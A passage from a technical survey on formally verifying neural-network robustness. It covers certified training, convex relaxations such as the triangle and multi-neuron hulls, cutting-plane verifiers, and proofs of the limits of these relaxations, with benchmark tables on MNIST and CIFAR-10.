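Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not be a problem when the aim is to build a network with a low proven error rather than to verify one that somebody else has trained, because training can adapt the network to the relaxation, as Wong and Kolter's method does. They cite Sven Gowal and colleagues, who in 2018 trained networks on bounds from plain interval arithmetic, the method Planet uses for its first pass. This is now called interval bound propagation (IBP), and training on proven bounds in general is called certified training.

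*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared such methods on one convolutional architecture with systematic tuning. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest, trains on a weighted mix of the loss on attacked images and the loss from interval bounds.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and withstands attack | Proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
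| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial (PGD) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

The verifier used branch and bound with constraints tighter than the triangle and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It still proved none of the first ten images robust on any adversarially trained network, which is what "about 0%" means. On the IBP networks, it proved robustness for nearly all the images on which the attacks had failed.

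Certified training closes the gap between robustness measured by attack and robustness that can be proved, but it does so by training a different network, which is less accurate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP network and the adversarially trained one withstand attacks on about the same share of images. The MTL-IBP network's robustness can be proved, but its accuracy on unperturbed images is 24 points lower.

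### Why looser bounds often train better

In practice, tighter relaxations usually give worse results, even though they should reduce this drawback by distorting the network less. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with each of five relaxations, then certified each trained network at ε = 0.3 using the relaxation it was trained with. They measured tightness separately, on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified images against ε, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation.

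| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Bound changes continuously with the weights | Sensitivity to the weights | Proven robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN with IBP's l and u | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

The most informative comparison is with hBox, which uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs and treats everything else exactly. It therefore certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best for IBP, as Jovanović and colleagues prove for any strictly tighter relaxation. Training with hBox still produces a worse network, so the problem must lie in the search for good weights.

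Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds, one of which is discontinuity. Consider the function ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], where w is a weight that training can adjust. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the lower line y ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 1. When w rises just above 0, CROWN switches to y ≥ x + w, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The true minimum is 1 on both sides of the switch. Training follows the slope of the bound, but just below w = 0 that slope is zero and doesn't reflect the drop.

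The other property is sensitivity. If all the first-layer weights shift along a straight line, IBP's bounds change in a piecewise linear way. CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds contain the fraction u/(u − l) at every unstable neuron. Each layer multiplies and adds such fractions, producing a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

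This explanation fits the table, but the five relaxations have overlapping defects, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, CROWN with IBP's l and u reached 41.1%, compared with 40.4% for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often harmed another, and no repaired version outperformed IBP.

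Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested the explanation more directly. They kept the relaxations unchanged and made the training loss continuous by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. With ordinary training, IBP reached 91.23% certified accuracy and DeepPoly 90.04%. With the faster of their two smoothing methods, DeepPoly reached 91.88% and IBP 90.46%. The tighter relaxation did better once the loss was smoothed, which is good evidence that the problem was in the optimisation. However, DeepPoly with smoothing was only 0.65 points better than IBP with ordinary training.

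Smoothing has not replaced interval bound propagation (IBP). *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes its popularity to how well it behaves in optimisation. Many of these methods, such as MTL-IBP, combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks, so their training loss is no longer a proven bound and a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

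Progress within this family has been uneven. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four methods the same automated tuning, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark, and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, two recent methods, MTL-IBP and SABR, gave the best trade-offs. SABR applies intervals to a small box around an attacked image. At 8/255, the differences between methods were modest, and plain IBP was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

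They also point out that researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the test images. When they themselves tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Published accuracies, probably including those from Mao and colleagues above, are therefore somewhat too high.

### No network for the maximum is exact

Even perfect training could not always find a network that computes the desired function and that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), whatever its width or depth, gets exact bounds from the relaxation on every box of inputs. The exact bounds are trivial to find by other means, though, because the maximum never decreases when an input grows, so it is enough to evaluate it at two corners of the box.

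The proof assumes that an exact network exists and zooms in on part of it:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a point with a small square around it in which every ReLU stays on, stays off, or switches exactly on that line.
2. Inside the square, the input of every switching ReLU is a multiple of x − y, or can be reduced to one. Sums and compositions of such ReLUs have a single bend, at x = y, so a linear function plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace them all. The triangle gives the convex hull of this simpler form, so the replacement never loosens the bounds.
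3. Only one network of the simpler form computes the maximum, namely y + ReLU(x − y). On a square of side s along the line x = y, its triangle bound is too high by s/2. The original network's bound is at least as loose there, which contradicts the assumption.

The triangle relaxation works much better on functions of one variable, such as |x|. Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that interval analysis cannot give exact bounds on every input range for any ReLU network that computes |x|. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every range for the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], its upper bounds on the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, while interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2.

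The same holds for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable. Such a function is a linear function plus positive multiples of ReLUs that bend at different points. The upper edge of each triangle is the straight line between the ReLU's values at the two ends of the input interval. Adding the same multiples of these lines to the linear function gives the line between the end points of the whole function, and a convex function has its maximum at one of those ends. This argument fails with two variables, because x − y reaches the ends of its range at only two corners of the square. At the other two corners the upper edge lies above the ReLU, and max(x, y) is largest at one of them.

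Tightness also affects how many networks of this form a relaxation can analyse exactly. Each ReLU in the construction can open to the left or right, and the triangle is exact for every combination, so the number of suitable networks grows exponentially with the number of bends. If the lower line is always y ≥ 0, the relaxation is exact for only one of them. Baader and colleagues see this as a reason to expect better networks from tighter relaxations, if the optimisation problems can be solved. They leave open whether the triangle can handle piecewise linear functions of one variable that are neither convex nor monotone.

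The impossibility result applies only to exact bounds. In 2020, Baader and colleagues showed that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance on every box. The same holds for the triangle, which is at least as tight. The two theorems are compatible because the error in the proof, s/2, shrinks as the square gets smaller. Neither theorem makes it easy to find such a network by training, and the low accuracies on CIFAR-10 suggest that current methods are far from finding one.

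Relaxing several neurons together removes the obstacle for the maximum function. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that such a relaxation can exactly bound a suitable network that computes the maximum. They also prove that these relaxations remain incomplete for ReLU networks in general.

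## Relaxations tighter than the triangle, 2019 to 2026

By 2020 researchers had published two ways to overcome the convex relaxation barrier. One relaxes several ReLUs of a layer jointly, and the other relaxes a single ReLU together with every input to its weighted sum. Both give inequalities tighter than the triangle's upper edge, but far too many to use at once, so much of the later work is about choosing among them with little computation.

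### Several ReLUs at once

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which takes the convex hull of k ReLUs jointly. In the paper's example, a = ReLU(x1 + x2) and b = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and the aim is to prove that a + 2b ≤ 4. The triangles' upper edges are a ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and b ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. At x1 = 1, x2 = −1, they allow a = 1 and b = 2, so the bound is 5, although the true value of a there is 0 because x1 + x2 = 0.

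Write s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2 for the two ReLU inputs. The joint hull for k = 2 replaces both upper edges with a single inequality:

2a + 2b − s − t ≤ 2

The inequality holds because 2·ReLU(s) − s = |s|, so it is equivalent to |s| + |t| ≤ 2, which is true everywhere in the square. Since s + t = 2x1, it simplifies to a + b ≤ 1 + x1, and 1 + x1 is at most 2. Adding b ≤ 2 gives a + 2b ≤ 4, which is the exact maximum.

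For a whole layer, the method works as follows:

1. Sort the unstable neurons into groups of k, putting those with the largest triangles together.
2. For each group, use DeepPoly to bound every combination of the ReLU inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 limits, or 8 for a pair.
3. Divide the region that these limits enclose into on and off cases, of which there are up to 2^k. Every ReLU in the group is linear within a case.
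4. Compute the convex hull of all the cases and add its inequalities to the LP.

The last step takes the most computation, because the hull has 2k dimensions and the work needed to compute it can grow exponentially with k. Singh and colleagues computed hulls only for groups of two or three. For groups of five, they combined the hulls of all ten triples.

The verifier kPoly combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly. On 9×200, a digit classifier with nine layers of about 200 neurons, kPoly proved 506 of 950 images robust at ε = 0.015, compared with 259 for DeepPoly. It took 464 seconds per image, while DeepPoly took about one. Some of the gain comes from kPoly also tightening l and u with LPs and encoding one layer exactly with integer variables. A test on 100 images with a convolutional network, ConvSmall, better isolates the effect of the joint constraints. The same verifier proved 35 images robust with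 joint constraints and 20 with triangles alone. Choosing the groups at random hardly changed the result, with 34 images proved robust.

Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box that encloses all possible outputs of the 9×200 network. It fell from 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one per digit, so compared with triangles, pairs narrow each output's range about fivefold on average and triples about eightfold.

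On four networks trained for robustness, kPoly proved only 25, 40, 38 and 2 more images robust than DeepPoly. DeepPoly had already proved most of the correctly classified images on these networks robust, so fewer were left for kPoly to prove.

### One ReLU with all its inputs

Joint hulls of this kind do not tighten the bound for the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which computes the maximum of x1 and x2. Mao and colleagues point out that this network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle and the bound stays at 1.5. The triangle is loose here because it relates the ReLU's output only to the difference x1 − x2, not to x1 and x2 individually. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues (2020) correct this by taking the convex hull over the output and all the individual inputs.

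Let y = ReLU(w1x1 + … + wnxn + b), where each input ranges over its own interval. Call the end of an input's interval that makes the sum smaller its low end, and the other its high end. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of the sum when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Suppose that ℓ(I) ≥ 0, but that moving one more input h to its low end would make the sum negative. Then

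y ≤ Σ wi(xi − lowi) + ℓ(I) · (xh − lowh)/(highh − lowh)

where Σ runs over the inputs in I. These inequalities, together with the two lower limits and the input intervals, describe the convex hull exactly.

In the maximum network, the low end of x1 is 0 and the low end of x2 is 1, because x2 has a negative weight. The sum x1 − x2 is 1 with both inputs high, 0 with either one low, and −1 with both low. So I must contain exactly one input, and ℓ(I) = 0. The two choices give

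y ≤ x1 and y ≤ 1 − x2

The second limit means that x2 + y ≤ 1, which is exact. The triangle's upper edge, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, is the average of these two limits. Since the output is a linear function of x1, x2 and y, the hull gives exact bounds on every other box of inputs too. Baader and colleagues proved that no network that computes the maximum gets exact bounds on every box from the triangle.

The same family also solves the example of Singh and colleagues. It contains a ≤ 1 + x2 and b ≤ 1 − x2, so a + 2b ≤ 3 − x2 ≤ 4. However, it treats a neuron's inputs as independent, which they usually are not in deeper layers. Joint constraints on several neurons can capture some of that dependence, so the two approaches are complementary.

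A neuron with n inputs can have up to ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) of these upper limits, where C counts the ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ inputs out of n. For 20 inputs that is about 1.8 million. A verifier doesn't have to list them all, because it can quickly find the tightest one at any given point. It computes how far each input is from its low end towards its high end, as a fraction of the interval, and adds inputs to I in increasing order of this fraction until the next one would make ℓ(I) negative. That input becomes h. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and a refinement reduces this to linear time.

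Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. FastC2V uses bound propagation and replaces a neuron's upper line with one of the new inequalities where this helps. The table compares them on 9×200 and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The kPoly times come from different computers.

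| Verifier | Relaxation | 9×200: images proved robust | Time per image | CIFAR-10 ConvSmall: images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | Two lines | 259 | 5.6 s | 359 | 2.8 s |
| Triangle LP | Triangle | 307 | 2,825 s | 373 | 38 s |
| FastC2V | Two lines, better upper line | 392 | 57 s | 390 | 15 s |
| kPoly | Joint hulls | 506 | 464 s | 399 | 86 s |
| OptC2V | Triangle with added inequalities | 528 | 3,451 s | 398 | 105 s |
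| No attack succeeded | | 911 | | 482 | |

OptC2V proved more images robust than the triangle LP on all seven networks tested, but took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long. FastC2V did so on six of the seven, and on 9×200 it took a fiftieth of the LP's time. One well-chosen upper line can therefore prove more images robust than an exact solution of the triangle LP. On 9×200, even OptC2V left 383 images undecided on which no attack had succeeded.

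### Making tighter constraints affordable

kPoly can handle only a few small groups because computing the exact hull for even four ReLUs takes several minutes. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) instead computes a slightly larger set. Its algorithm splits the region at zero for one neuron at a time, then merges the pieces in reverse order, adding one output variable at each step. The hull problems therefore start small, and four ReLUs take less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found it best to use this speed for many more overlapping groups of three rather than for larger groups. On 9×200, PRIMA proved 624 images robust at 395 seconds each.

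PRIMA also scales to a steering network with more than 100,000 neurons, although the benefit there depends on the size of the perturbation. At 1/255 per pixel, a GPU version of DeepPoly gave a proven average steering error of 10.35° in 1.55 seconds per image. PRIMA lowered this only to 10.17° and took 130 seconds per image.

The next step was to allow constraints across layers. In the integer encoding, where a neuron's z is 1 for on and 0 for off, a cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every whole-number solution but excludes some of the fractional ones that the triangle relaxation allows. Integer-programming solvers routinely generate cutting planes, which can link neurons in any layers. Bound propagation could not use them until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN. This method gives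 each cut a nonnegative multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for split conditions, and tunes the multipliers by gradient steps. An integer-programming solver with its own branching turned off searches for cuts on the CPU, while the GPU runs branch and bound and adds new cuts as they arrive.

On the CIFAR-10 Base network, GCP-CROWN settled all 100 properties in an average of 4 seconds and 2,581 branches. β-CROWN with the same branching rule averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 branches, and timed out on 3% of them. On a harder set of 30 properties, of which at most 27 are true, GCP-CROWN proved 23 in an average of 145 seconds per property. The best tools in the 2021 competition had proved 11. GCP-CROWN has since become part of α,β-CROWN.

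However, integer-programming solvers scale poorly to large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, which derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property when neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. No counterexample has that combination, so any counterexample satisfies z1 + z2 + (1 − z3) ≤ 2. Planet's learned clauses exclude combinations in the same way, but the inequality also tightens the relaxation in branches where these neurons are not yet fixed. BICCOS handles benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

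The advantage of BICCOS on small networks is less clear. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a small digit classifier, limiting the Euclidean size of the whole change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. BICCOS proved 38% of images robust in 198 seconds each, compared with 36% in 302 seconds for β-CROWN and 41% in 173 seconds for GCP-CROWN.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, published in May, go the other way and add very few joint constraints. They score neurons with a rule adapted from branch and bound, pick the best two or three in one layer, and generate joint inequalities only for those. This happens once, before the search starts, because repeating it in every branch would take too long. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries:

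| Bounds before the search | Queries settled | Mean time per settled query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on two or three neurons | 301 | 619 s |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Applying joint constraints to nearly all neurons took most of the almost four-hour time limit, except on a network with multiplications and a softmax. There, this approach settled all 36 queries, while the partial method settled 29. About two thirds of the partial method's gain over DeepPoly comes from a single network, and most of the networks use leaky ReLUs. Shmuel and Katz did not compare the partial method with GPU verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

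### Balls and ellipsoids instead of intervals

Intervals approximate the set of allowed inputs poorly when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean norm. The allowed inputs then form a ball, and in n dimensions the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices and can represent a ball, gives much better bounds, but its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

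SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming only to derive a formula for bound propagation. Its linear bounds hold over a ball that contains all of a layer's ReLU inputs, instead of over a separate interval for each neuron, and this adds one parameter per layer. It was tested on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons that was trained to limit how much small input changes affect its outputs. SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% of images robust at 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN proved 2.5% at 47 seconds per image.

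Without such training, the balls become too large because a weight matrix stretches and tilts them. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the stretched and tilted shape, which is the exact image of the previous layer's set under the weights. On five networks without the special training, this raised the share of images proved robust by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over earlier methods.

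### The universal convex barrier

None of these relaxations is exact for every network, and Mao and colleagues proved that no relaxation with a fixed reach can be. They call this the universal convex barrier, and a computer has checked the proofs in the language Lean. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and begins with

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5)

The output is |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which takes four more ReLUs to compute. If both of the first ReLUs are on, u1 + u2 = −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either is off, its term alone is 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

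The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce (u1, u2) = (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. No input produces (1, 1), but a layerwise relaxation constrains each layer only in terms of the one before it, so constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point. The relaxation's lower bound is therefore at most 0, even if it relaxes all the neurons of each layer jointly and optimally. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

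The problem remains even if we relax several layers jointly. We can insert layers that pass u1 and u2 on unchanged until no block of jointly relaxed layers spans both the first and last parts of the network. This works for blocks that cover any fixed fraction of the network's depth below 100%. A joint hull of all the layers would be exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

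In the example, splitting the first two ReLUs at zero gives the exact bound of 1, even with triangles for the rest. Mao and colleagues also compared how many subproblems branch and bound needs in the worst case before its bounds are certain to be exact. With single-neuron relaxations, it has to fix every unstable neuron. With the best layerwise relaxation, it can stop once the set of reachable values in every layer is convex, so it never needs more subproblems and on some networks needs exponentially fewer. The comparison excludes the computation needed to find the joint hulls, which can itself be exponential. It also has little bearing on ordinary queries, where a verifier can stop as soon as its bound is good enough to prove the property.

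Mao and colleagues' other positive result is that any network has an equivalent, for a given input region, that the best layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range. They present this as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, citing a theorem of Baader and colleagues. But that theorem requires one network to be exact on every box, and clipping for a single region also works with the triangle. For example, if f is the output of the maximum network on [0, 1]², replacing it with 1 − ReLU(1 − f) leaves the function unchanged there, because f never exceeds 1, but lowers the triangle's upper bound from 1.5 to 1. Choosing the constant 1 requires knowing the maximum, and the general construction likewise requires the output's exact minimum and maximum, which are the values the verifier is meant to compute.
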